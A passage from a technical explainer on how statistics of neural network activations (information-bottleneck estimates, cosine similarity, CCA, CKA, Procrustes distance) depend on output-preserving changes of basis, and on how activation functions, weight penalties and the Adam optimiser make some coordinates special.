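Small amounts of such noise add few errors. A digit classifier made 50 errors on average without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and 2,200 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Ordinary computers also limit precision, but only slightly. When Saxe and colleagues computed the information at full machine precision for 4,096 examples, it stayed at the maximum of 12 bits in most layers throughout training.

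### The information bottleneck dispute

The dispute began with the claim that networks generalise because they spend most of their training compressing the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small tanh networks to sort 4,096 patterns into two classes, and divided each neuron's range into 30 bins. The information about the input, estimated from these bins, first rose and then slowly fell. They attributed the fall to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples, and believed that this compression was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting.

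Saxe and colleagues reproduced the fall and removed it by replacing tanh with ReLU. They traced the fall to saturation. As the weights of a tanh neuron grow, its output approaches −1 or 1 on almost every input, so nearly all the activity lands in the two end bins and the estimate drops to about 1 bit. When they spaced the bins more closely near −1 and 1, the fall disappeared in most layers. Training on the whole data set at every step, instead of on random batches, produced a similar fall, and linear networks generalised without one. They did find limited compression when some of the inputs were irrelevant to the task. The information about those inputs fell while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase.

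Goldfeld and colleagues then explained that the binned curves had measured clustering. Since tanh is strictly increasing, different input patterns produce different activation vectors for almost all weights, so the exact information in the original experiment could not have fallen. The binned estimate fell because vectors from the same class moved closer together and more of them shared a bin. In networks with real noise, clustering did reduce the information, because the noise made nearby vectors harder to tell apart. This happened even in a linear network, so saturation is not the only cause.

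The experiments also weaken the link between compression and generalisation. A noisy tanh network that compressed reached 97% test accuracy, but its test loss rose late in training. With a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, the network did not compress, and it reached 98% without the late rise in loss. This compares only one pair of networks, and the penalty may have helped in other ways, but it shows that a network can generalise well without compressing.

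*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that ReLU networks can generalise without a compression phase, and reformulates the theory in response. The most careful recent test is Nothnagel and Geiger's *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026). The hidden neurons in their networks output only 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the weighted sum, so the mutual information is finite without added noise or further binning. Multiplying a weighted sum by a positive number does not change its sign, so the mutual information does not depend on scale either.

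The number of samples still limits how large a layer one can measure. A layer of $D$ such neurons has $2^D$ possible patterns. In a test with 1,000 samples from a distribution of known entropy, the estimate was too low for layers of about seven or more neurons and levelled off at $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger therefore measured layers of about ten neurons or fewer, mostly with 10,000 test images. They calculate that an earlier study of neurons stored at 8 bits would have needed about $10^{35}$ samples for a layer of eight neurons.

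Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks on four data sets. In a large majority of their experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak, so compression was common. Within each architecture, they compared networks trained with different penalties on squared weights. In 12 of 19 comparisons, the networks whose layers kept more information were significantly more accurate. In four they were significantly less accurate, and in three there was no clear relation. Two of the 12 involve layers too wide for reliable estimates. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose information because it discards irrelevant detail or because it fails to learn the task, and a strong weight penalty can cause that failure.

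Conklin and colleagues use a different estimate to support the original account for large language models. They scale each activation vector to length one and softly assign it to the nearest of many random directions. They measure how much information this assignment carries about the preceding tokens and about the following ones, mostly one token at a time. In their data, models below 7 billion parameters compressed poorly late in training. Across six model families, the ratio of information about the following tokens to information about the preceding ones correlated with benchmark performance.

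Scaling vectors to length one removes the effect of their size, and rotating the residual stream changes the estimate only because the directions are chosen at random. The method therefore suits RMSNorm transformers better than neuron-by-neuron binning would. But the estimate still depends on how softly the method assigns vectors to directions, a step the model itself does not contain. A fall in the estimate shows that vectors for different tokens have moved closer in direction, though later layers may still be able to separate them.

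### Choi and colleagues' correlation with error

Choi and colleagues found that mutual information was the only measure in their comparison that tracked performance. Across the digit classifiers trained with their twelve regularisers, generalisation error correlated with both a lower bound on $I(x;h)$ (0.84) and an upper bound (0.78). $I(h;y)$ was almost the same for all twelve. They concluded that regularisers may improve performance indirectly, by reducing the representation's information about the input.

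The bounds are from the same noise-based family as those above, so the size of the activity could explain much of the correlation. Several of the best-performing regularisers, including DeCov, also shrank the activity. Average positive activity has a correlation of only 0.41 with test error across all twelve networks, but 0.83 without the two trained with rank penalties.

One reason to treat those two separately is that their activity, though large, lies almost entirely along one direction and so adds little to a noise-based estimate. In the Gaussian formula with unit noise, a total variance of 100 gives 3.33 bits if it lies along one direction and 17.3 bits if it is spread evenly over ten directions.

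The average of positive values ignores how often neurons are inactive, so a fairer measure of size includes the zeros. Multiplying that average by the share of nonzero entries gives a rough average over all activity. Mutual information is measured in bits, so the natural scale for comparison is the logarithm of this average, which has a correlation of 0.74 with test error across all twelve networks. Excluding the penalty on total activity, which produced by far the smallest activity, the correlation is 0.64.

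Size alone therefore predicts error nearly as well as the bounds do. This comparison covers only twelve networks on an easy task, so it doesn't prove that size explains the correlation between the bounds and error. To test this, one could rescale each trained layer to the same average size, undo the change in the next layer, and compute the bounds again. The test errors would stay the same, so if the correlation disappeared, it must have come from size. Even if the correlation remained, the bounds would still depend on the noise level, which Choi and colleagues do not report.

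One can rescale a ReLU layer's activity without changing any prediction, so smaller activity cannot by itself lower error. If shrinking activity helps, it must do so by changing what the network learns.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition instead of adding noise. They begin with an encrypted message, which carries full information about the plain text but is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. Their measure therefore specifies a set $\mathcal V$ of permitted decoders, which turn an activation vector into a probability for each possible answer:

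$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to y) = H_{\mathcal V}(y) - H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid h).$$

A decoder's loss is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. The term $H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid h)$ is the lowest loss that any permitted decoder can achieve using $h$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(y)$ is the lowest loss among permitted decoders that ignore $h$. If every decoder is permitted, the difference $H_{\mathcal V}(y)-H_{\mathcal V}(y\mid h)$ is the ordinary mutual information between $h$ and $y$.

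The two neurons that carry equal information about a class now get different values. Suppose the decoders may divide a neuron's range with a limited number of thresholds and give one probability to each part:

| Thresholds allowed | Neuron with outputs 0, 1, 2, 3 | Neuron with outputs 0, 2, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| 3 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Processing can increase usable information. For example, a layer that rearranges 0, 2, 1, 3 into 0, 1, 2, 3 makes the class easier to read. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't apply to it, which is consistent with later layers often making answers easier to read. Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate usable information reliably from samples if the set of decoders is simple enough.

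The choice of decoders determines which changes leave usable information the same. Unpenalised linear decoders with a bias can compensate for any invertible affine map, so the value stays the same under every change that a linear layer permits. If each decoder reads only one neuron, a rotation can change the value. When the target is a list of numbers and the decoder makes linear predictions with a fixed spread, usable information equals the total variance of the target multiplied by $R^2$, the share of that variance that the best linear prediction explains.

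*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) applies this idea to nine image classifiers. It fits a linear decoder that uses a convolutional layer's output to reconstruct the patch of input that produced it, and reports $R^2$ on held-out images. In seven networks, the decoder recovered almost all of the variance at the first layer whose filters cover more than one position, but only 10% to 40% at the last such layer. Trained weights preserved more of the input than random weights in some networks and less in others, so training did not consistently make layers discard their input.

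This measure does not change under any invertible affine map of the layer's output, but it depends on the scale of the layer's input. Suppose a layer receives two independent values $a$ and $b$ with variance 1 and passes on only $a$. The decoder recovers half of the input's total variance, so $R^2$ is 0.5. If the previous layer multiplies $a$ by 10 and this layer divides its weight for $a$ by 10, this layer's output and the network's predictions stay the same, but $R^2$ rises to 100/101, or about 0.99.

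## Similarity between inputs and between networks

People also use activation vectors to judge which inputs are alike. For example, a search tool may return the documents whose vectors lie closest to the query's. Researchers similarly compare whole representations to judge whether two networks have learned the same thing. Every such measure is unaffected by certain changes to a layer. For the measures in common use, these match the changes that leave the network's outputs the same in some layers, but not in others.

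### Two inputs in one network

The cosine similarity of two activation vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. After an invertible map $Q$ it becomes

$$\cos(Qu, Qv) = \frac{u^{\top}Gv}{\sqrt{u^{\top}Gu}\,\sqrt{v^{\top}Gv}}, \qquad G = Q^{\top}Q.$$

A rotation has $G = I$, so the cosine stays the same. Multiplying all activity by $c$ gives $G = c^2I$, and the cosine again stays the same because the factor $c^2$ cancels. Every other invertible map changes the angle between some pair of vectors.

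The network that outputs $2a+b$ shows how large this effect can be for three inputs: A with $a=1$ and $b=1$, B with $a=1$ and $b=-1$, and C with $a=0$ and $b=1$.

| Hidden neurons | Readout | Cosine of A and B | Cosine of A and C | Nearest to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a, b)$ | $(2, 1)$ | 0 | 0.71 | C |
| $(a, a+b)$ | $(1, 1)$ | 0.45 | 0.89 | C |
| $(10a, b)$ | $(0.2, 1)$ | 0.98 | 0.10 | B |

Adding a constant to each neuron can also change the cosine between two inputs, because the angle is measured from the origin. Adding 10 to both neurons in the first row raises the cosine of A and B from 0 to 0.995, but the next layer's bias can cancel the shift and keep the network's outputs the same.

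In a ReLU layer, rescaling individual neurons is generally the only change available that preserves the network's outputs. Two activation vectors with no active neuron in common always have a cosine of 0, but if they share one, scaling it up can bring their cosine arbitrarily close to 1. Cosines in the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer are safer, because the only output-preserving changes there are rotations and a common scale factor, which leave cosines unchanged. Folding the normalisation gains into the next weights can still change cosines between vectors taken after the gains.

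Cain measured the effect in the two image classifiers described earlier, whose predictions all stayed the same after an invertible map of the final hidden vectors. The cosine between two images' vectors changed by 0.13 on average in the digit classifier and by 0.05 in the CIFAR-10 network. Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the map, and divided the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten with an overlap of 0.72 share about 8.4 images, so about 16% of the neighbours changed, rather than the roughly 28% that Cain reports.

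The size of these changes depends on the map. In a further test on CIFAR-10, Cain varied the ratio between a map's largest and smallest stretch. The cosines did not change at a ratio of 1, which is a rotation. At a ratio of 20, they changed by 0.08 on average, and 37% of the images got a different nearest neighbour. A stronger distortion would have produced larger changes, so none of these figures measures how unreliable cosines are in general.

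One remedy is to whiten the layer first. With $\mu$ for the mean and $C$ for the covariance matrix, the inner product of two whitened vectors is $(u-\mu)^{\top}C^{-1}(v-\mu)$. An invertible affine map with matrix $Q$ turns $C^{-1}$ into $Q^{-\top}C^{-1}Q^{-1}$, which cancels the $Q$ on either side, so cosines between whitened vectors stay the same under any affine change that a linear layer can undo. However, whitening enlarges low-variance directions, which may hold mostly noise. In Cain's digit classifier the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretches the smallest direction about 49 times as much as the largest.

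### Training objectives that leave cosines free

Cain inserted the map after training, but Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a case where the training objective itself does not determine the cosines. They studied recommender systems that predict which items a user will choose. The data matrix $X$ has a row for each user and a column for each item, and the model approximates it by $XAB^{\top}$. This is a linear network with one hidden layer. In this network, a user's hidden vector is a row of $XA$, and an item's vector is a row of $B$, the matrix of readout weights. Practitioners often compare items by the cosines between their rows of $B$.

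Steck and colleagues compared two objectives, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

$$\lVert X - XAB^{\top}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert AB^{\top}\rVert^2, \qquad \lVert X - XAB^{\top}\rVert^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert XA\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2\right).$$

The first depends on $A$ and $B$ only through their product. For any diagonal matrix $D$ with positive entries, replacing $A$ and $B$ with $AD$ and $BD^{-1}$ leaves that product unchanged, so the new pair does equally well. But the inner product of two items becomes $b_i^{\top}D^{-2}b_j$, so their cosine similarity can change too.

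Suppose there are two items and the best product is

$$AB^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4\\0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix} = V\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix}V^{\top},$$

where $V$ is a rotation by 45° with a reflection. One can put the diagonal matrix into $A$, put it into $B$, or split it evenly. The cosine of the two items is then 0, 0.98 or 0.8, and the predictions are identical. Steck and colleagues prove the first case for any number of items, provided that the hidden layer is as wide as the number of items: some optimal solution makes every item perpendicular to every other. They call this result "bizarre".

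In the second objective, the penalty covers the two factors separately. Let $p$ be the part of $\lVert XA\rVert^2$ that comes from one hidden dimension, and $q$ the part of $\lVert B\rVert^2$ from the same dimension. Rescaling that dimension by $d$ changes the penalty from $p+q$ to

$$d^2p + \frac{q}{d^2},$$

which has its minimum at a single positive value of $d$. An optimal solution is already at that minimum, so any rescaling makes it worse. Rotations remain free, but they don't affect cosines.

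The second objective gives unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best measure of meaning, and they cite earlier experiments in which the first objective predicted unseen data better. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, with 50 hidden dimensions. Three moderate choices of $D$ gave different patterns of item similarity, though the comparison was by eye. One remedy they suggest is to compute cosines from the predicted scores $XAB^{\top}$, which are the same for every $D$.

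Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training objective, not the cosine. If training holds every item vector at length one, the vectors cannot be rescaled without breaking that constraint. Normalising after training does not help, because the cosine already divides by the lengths. The two positions are closer than the title suggests, since Steck and colleagues also recommend training on the cosine directly.

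Bouhsine's proof has a gap, however. A rescaled item vector keeps length one if $\sum_i (d_i^{-2}-1)\,b_i^2 = 0$. Bouhsine concludes that $b_i$ must be zero wherever $d_i \ne 1$, but positive and negative terms can also cancel. For example, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ both keep length one when their first squared coordinate is multiplied by 1.5 and their second by 0.5, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. The claim holds when the items' vectors of squared coordinates span the whole space, as they usually do if there are at least as many items as dimensions.

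Even then, it covers only diagonal maps. A general map $Q$ keeps the item lengths if $b^{\top}(Q^{\top}Q - I)b = 0$ for every item $b$. With 50 dimensions, the symmetric matrix $Q^{\top}Q - I$ has 1,275 free entries, and each item supplies one condition. The 1,000 items in the simulation would therefore leave at least 275 independent ways to alter the cosines. Fixing the user vectors at length one as well would normally remove this freedom. Contrastive methods such as CLIP, which matches images to captions, normalise both sets of vectors during training.

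### Three measures for comparing networks

To compare two networks, run the same $N$ inputs through both and subtract each neuron's mean, which gives two matrices $H$ and $H'$.

**Canonical correlation analysis** (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the first network's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,w'} \operatorname{corr}(Hw,\ H'w').$$

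After finding the first pair of weighted sums, one from each layer, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The similarity score is usually the average of the correlations or of their squares. CCA is invariant under all invertible affine maps of either layer because the weights can compensate for the map.

**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) compares the two similarity matrices, $HH^{\top}$ and $H'H'^{\top}$. In its linear form it treats each as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine between the lists:

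$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert H^{\top}H'\rVert^2}{\lVert H^{\top}H\rVert\ \lVert H'^{\top}H'\rVert}.$$

Rotations and uniform scaling leave CKA unchanged. Shifts do too, because CKA subtracts the means. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA as a measure for neural networks, show that it resembles CCA, but weights each pair of directions by the variance along both.

**Procrustes distance** rotates one representation onto the other as well as possible and measures what is left:

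$$d = \min_{R^{\top}R = I}\ \lVert HR - H'\rVert.$$

This measure is invariant under rotation but not under scaling, unless both matrices are first rescaled to the same size. Klabunde and colleagues note that it behaves like a true distance, in that the distance between two networks is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

The table compares the layer with neurons $(a,b)$ to three other layers from which a network can also compute the output $2a+b$. The Procrustes distance is a root mean square over inputs.

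| Second layer | Mean canonical correlation | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a, b)$ rotated by 45° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $(a, a+b)$ | 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| $(10a, b)$ | 1 | 0.71 | 9 |

The first layer here has uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, so CKA equals √(PR/n), where PR is the second layer's participation ratio, an estimate of its rank, and n is that layer's width. When a change of scale raises or lowers PR, it therefore does the same to CKA.

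### The case for ignoring every invertible map

The best argument for CCA's invariance is the converse result mentioned earlier: under certain conditions, networks with equal outputs have final hidden layers that differ only by an invertible linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, give a short proof for any model that turns a final hidden vector $f(x)$ and a readout vector $g(y)$ for each possible answer into probabilities:

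$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)^{\top}g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)^{\top}g(y')}}.$$

Most classifiers and language models have this form. Suppose a second model, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities. Dividing the probability of answer $y_1$ by that of $y_2$ removes the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\bigl(g'(y_1)-g'(y_2)\bigr)^{\top}f'(x) = \bigl(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\bigr)^{\top}f(x).$$

Suppose the hidden layer has $D$ dimensions and we choose $D$ pairs of answers. For each network, the differences between the paired answers' output weight vectors form the columns of a square matrix, $L$ for one network and $L'$ for the other. Because the networks have the same outputs, $L'^{\top}f'(x) = L^{\top}f(x)$. If both matrices are invertible, $f'(x) = L'^{-\top}L^{\top}f(x)$ for every input, so the two layers are related by an invertible linear map. Such a map doesn't change CCA scores, but CKA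 can give two models with identical outputs different scores against a third.

The condition requires at least $D+1$ possible answers. GPT-2 easily meets it, with about 50,000 tokens and at most a couple of thousand dimensions, but a ten-class classifier with a final layer of 512 neurons does not. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using a version of CCA that first drops the low-variance directions. The models were much more alike in their final layers than in the three earlier layers tested. They don't compute the same function, so the result goes beyond what the theorem predicts.

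Very little of this holds when the outputs are only nearly equal, according to Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*. They construct pairs of models whose hidden vectors form one cluster per class, with the clusters arranged in a different order in each model, and then lengthen all the readout vectors. Both models become nearly certain of the same class on every input, so their output distributions converge, but the hidden vectors don't change.

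| Length of readout vectors | Difference between outputs (KL divergence) | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

This is because the proof uses ratios of probabilities, and unlikely answers barely affect KL divergence. If one model gives an answer a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the divergence hardly changes, but the log-probabilities differ by 6.9. Nielsen and colleagues define a stricter distance that compares log-probabilities for nearly all the answers, and prove that a small distance forces the hidden layers to be close to linearly related.

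Their evidence from trained networks is more modest. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a two-dimensional final layer more than once. In one run the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The mean canonical correlation between the two runs was 0.55, although their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. But the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well without having nearly equal outputs. In a separate test on artificial data, wider networks were more similar to each other in both their outputs and their hidden layers.

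No such theorem can hold in general for earlier layers, because some of their activity may not affect the output, as described in the section on rank. For example, with three independent inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, one network can have neurons $(a,b)$ and another $(a,c)$. If both use the readout $(2,0)$, both output $2a$, but the mean canonical correlation and the CKA between their neurons are only 0.5. A low score on an intermediate layer therefore doesn't show that two networks compute different functions.

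### The case for ignoring only rotations

Kornblith and colleagues object that a similarity measure invariant to all invertible linear maps can fail to distinguish between representations. Suppose a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and two representations $H$ and $H'$, with one row for each of the $N$ inputs, both have rank $N$. If they are not already square, we can add rows to each, keeping all its rows linearly independent, until both are square and invertible. Multiplying the inverse of the first square matrix by the second gives an invertible matrix that maps $H$ to $H'$. Any such measure must then give $H$ and $H'$ the same score against every third representation, even if one comes from a trained network and the other from random weights.

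Using more inputs avoids this extreme, but unrelated neurons still score above zero. If their activity is normally distributed, the mean squared canonical correlation is about $D/N$, which is 0.2 for 1,000 neurons ($D$) and 5,000 inputs ($N$). The standard form of CKA is also biased, giving about $D/(N+D)$, or 0.17, if the neurons also have equal variance. CKA's bias is smaller in layers where a few directions account for most of the variance.

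They also argue that the amount of variance along a direction carries information. Networks that start from different random weights develop similar directions of large variance, and therefore similar distances between images. CCA, however, gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as the direction with the most. As explained earlier, gradient descent is also invariant to rotations in the linear case, but not to other maps.

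The measures were tested by training ten copies of a network from different starting weights and checking how often a layer's most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same position.

| Where they measured | CCA (mean squared) | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-layer image classifier | 10.6% | 99.3% |
| Transformer, after normalisation | 87.8% | 78.6% |
| Transformer, after the learned scaling of each component | 87.8% | 95.6% |
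| Transformer, output of attention or feed-forward block | 95.3% | 86.0% |
| Transformer, residual stream | 95.2% | 73.6% |

CCA did about as well as guessing on the image classifier, but it beat linear CKA in three of four places on the transformers. The transformer test used 75,804 tokens, far more than the width of any layer, so CCA's main weakness hardly mattered. Which measure works better evidently depends on the network and the amount of data.

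The rows before and after the learned scaling bear on the argument about size. CCA does not distinguish between them, and Kornblith and colleagues count this against CCA because the scaling follows a pattern that recurs across networks. But one can fold the scaling into the next weights without changing any output, so CKA is detecting a regularity of training that the network's function does not determine. That is a reason to use CKA when studying how networks learn. A stronger reason applies to the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, where CKA ignores every permitted change.

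### Measures for ReLU layers

Neither choice matches the changes that a ReLU layer allows. Its neurons can be rescaled individually without changing the network's outputs, but most rotations would change them, whereas CKA is invariant to rotation and not to per-neuron scaling. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure invariant to both would be invariant to all invertible linear maps, because every invertible matrix is a rotation followed by a scaling along the axes and another rotation.

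Godfrey and colleagues therefore give up the rotations. They divide each neuron's activity by its overall size, which removes the scaling, and then look for the reordering $P$ of neurons that brings the two layers closest:

$$1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt D}\,\min_P \lVert \tilde H - \tilde H'P\rVert.$$

The score is 1 only if the two layers match up to reordering and positive scaling of their neurons. Dead neurons must be removed before computing it because their size is zero. In 32 pairs of small image classifiers, the score was 0.62 at the third layer and 0.44 at the tenth. The version that allows rotations gave 0.77 and 0.51 at the same layers.

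Their ReLU version of CKA replaces the inner product of two inputs with the largest product at any single neuron, $\max_k \tilde h_{ik}\tilde h_{jk}$. This number stays the same when the neurons are reordered but changes when they are mixed. It is not positive semidefinite, a property on which the theory of CKA relies. They acknowledge this in correcting an earlier version of the paper and suggest a replacement based on $\exp(-c\sum_k|\tilde h_{ik}-\tilde h_{jk}|)$.

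The argument for these measures would be weak if reordering and scaling explained none of the differences between trained networks. Godfrey and colleagues tested this by stitching, which joins the lower layers of one classifier to the upper layers of another through a small trainable layer. When that layer could be any affine map, the combined network nearly matched the originals' accuracy of 91%. When it could only reorder and scale neurons, the combined network lost less than 10 percentage points at every ReLU layer but one. Reordering and scaling thus explain much of the difference between separately trained networks, but leave a real part of it unexplained.

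The same standardisation can keep cosines between inputs unchanged when the neurons in a ReLU layer are rescaled. Some researchers describe an input by its cosines to a fixed set of anchor inputs, so that a readout trained on one network's cosines can be used on another's. Rotation and uniform scaling do not change these cosines. In *Relative Representations*, García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) first subtract each neuron's mean and divide by its standard deviation, which makes the cosines invariant under per-neuron scaling, reordering and shifts. This improved transfer between networks in tests on text in several languages.

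They give up invariance under general rotations, and argue that this loses little in high dimensions because reordering a random vector's components can approximate any rotation of it. But the reordering that works differs from one vector to the next, and comparing an input with its anchors requires the same reordering for all of them. The original cosines are the better choice for the residual stream.

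## What makes some coordinates special in a trained network

Many networks can compute the same function, but training is more likely to produce some of them than others. This is the main objection to dismissing a statistic because it can change while the function stays the same. If the activation function, the weight penalty or the optimiser regularly leads to one kind of network, that network's statistics may carry information about how it learned or how it works. These three influences restrict different statistics, and none restricts them all.

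### Activation functions

A ReLU layer generally permits only positive scaling and reordering of its neurons, so each neuron's axis stays an axis under every permitted change. Godfrey and colleagues prove that these scalings and reorderings are the only invertible linear maps that keep the set of positive neuron axes intact, and that no finite set of directions that mix neurons stays intact under all of them. This makes the neurons mathematically special, but it doesn't show whether a person can interpret them.

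Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Network Dissection*, using a version of the image classifier AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They examined the 256 units of its fifth convolutional layer, each of which produces a map of activity over the image. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activity was in the top 0.5%, and compared these with regions that people had labelled pixel by pixel as objects, parts, materials and colours. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its regions and the concept's overlapped on more than 4% of the area covered by one or both. The layer's score was the number of different concepts its units detected.

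A random rotation of the 256 units reduced the number of concepts they detected by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. If meaningful directions were common, rotation would change which concepts the units detected but not how many. An extra matrix that undoes the rotation before the next layer would restore every prediction, so the number of detected concepts can fall while accuracy stays the same.

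Godfrey and colleagues repeated the test to find out whether the ReLU was responsible. They used ResNet-50, in which each block adds its output to a running total and then applies a ReLU. They trained a second version without that ReLU, and it reached 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet. They also tested ConvNeXt, a newer network that has no ReLU after the addition.

| Network | ReLU after the addition | Share of interpretable units after rotation |
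|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Fell |
| ResNet-50, modified | No | Stayed about the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | Rose |

This fits the algebra, since the next weights can undo a rotation only if no ReLU comes in between. But both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so their counts had less room to fall. Freedom to rotate also doesn't explain the rise in ConvNeXt, because it would make the neurons as interpretable as random directions, not less.

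### Weight penalties

A ReLU layer's permitted changes leave the scale of each neuron free. A penalty on squared weights removes this freedom. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights have norm 4 (the square root of their sum of squares) and its outgoing weights have norm 1. Multiplying the incoming weights by $c$ and dividing the outgoing weights by $c$ changes the sum of squares to

$$16c^2 + \frac{1}{c^2}.$$

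The sum is 17 at $c=1$ and reaches its minimum of 8 at $c=\tfrac12$, where both norms are 2. In general, the penalty is lowest when the two norms are equal. Minimizing it therefore determines the neuron's scale, so the layer's covariances, rank estimates and cosines are no longer arbitrary as far as they depended on that scale.

Training may take a long time to get there. Write $w$ and $v$ for the incoming and outgoing weights, and $g_w$ and $g_v$ for the gradients of the loss. Since scaling doesn't change the loss, $w\cdot g_w = v\cdot g_v$. Gradient descent with very small steps therefore shrinks or grows the two squared norms by equal amounts, and only the penalty changes their difference. For a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2)$,

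$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\lVert w\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2\right) = -2\lambda\left(\lVert w\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2\right).$$

The difference starts at 15 in the example and stays there without a penalty. With $\lambda = 0.0001$ and a learning rate of 0.1, it shrinks exponentially, halving about every 35,000 steps.

Batch normalisation cancels any scaling of the weights before it, as Godfrey and colleagues point out. The penalty can then shrink a neuron's incoming weights without changing its activity, because the scale of that activity depends on the gain that the normalisation applies afterwards.

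In a linear layer, the penalty is lowest when $W_1W_1^{\top} = W_2^{\top}W_2$, which rules out every invertible map except rotations. Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that rotations remain free because they leave both sums of squares unchanged. So the penalty determines the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, but the correlations can still vary.

The penalty also shrinks the incoming weights of any neuron that the next layer does not use, which reduces the extra activity that could raise the rank. It does not remove duplicates, because two copies of a neuron, each with the original's incoming and outgoing weights divided by $\sqrt2$, have the same total sum of squares as the original. A layer with spare neurons can therefore have a higher average correlation without increasing the penalty.

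### Why Adam can favour axes and gradient descent cannot

Plain gradient descent can change equivalent linear networks in different ways, as the two-neuron example showed earlier. Rescaling the weights alone can change how fast a network learns. For example, a linear neuron with an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 at first learns about twice as fast as an equivalent one with weights of 2 and 2.

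If we rotate a linear layer and undo the rotation in the next weights, the gradients and training steps rotate in the same way. The rotated network therefore computes the same function as the original throughout training, so gradient descent has no tendency to align anything with the axes unless an activation function or the starting weights introduce one.

Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's own gradient. In the first step, every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by nearly the same amount. A gradient of $(1, 0)$ gives a step proportional to $(1, 0)$. Rotating that gradient by 45° gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, and Adam's step becomes proportional to $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 times as long. A gradient of $(10, 0.1)$ also gives a step proportional to $(1, 1)$, although the gradient points almost entirely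 along the first coordinate. Adam's course stays the same only when one reorders the coordinates or flips their signs.

Singh showed this by training pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function, though one had its queries and keys rotated by a random matrix. Both networks trained on the same data in the same order. With gradient descent, they remained equivalent up to rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as two copies that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%, so they no longer computed the same attention scores.

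The choice of optimiser also affected rank. In another experiment, Singh used several optimisers to reconstruct a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 by fitting a product of two factors to a set of measurements. There were too few measurements to determine the matrix.

| Optimiser | Keeps rotated copies equivalent | Error in the reconstructed matrix | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | 0.570 | 14.5 |
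| Adam with one step size per row | Yes | 0.461 | 9.0 |
| Adam with one step size for all weights | Yes | 0.201 | 5.4 |

Giving each row a single step size restores the rotation symmetry but closes only about 30% of the gap in error, so most of the gap must have another cause. Singh attributes the rest to Adam's unequal step sizes, which let weak directions grow almost as early as strong ones.

### Outliers in the residual stream

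The residual stream is the best place to look for axes that come from the optimiser, because no activation function acts on it directly. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a language model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-component residual stream. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 components reached extreme values, which would be very unlikely if the model spread its information over random directions.

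They measured the effect by the kurtosis of each token's vector,

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac1D\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac1D\sum_k (x_k-\bar x)^2\right)^2},$$

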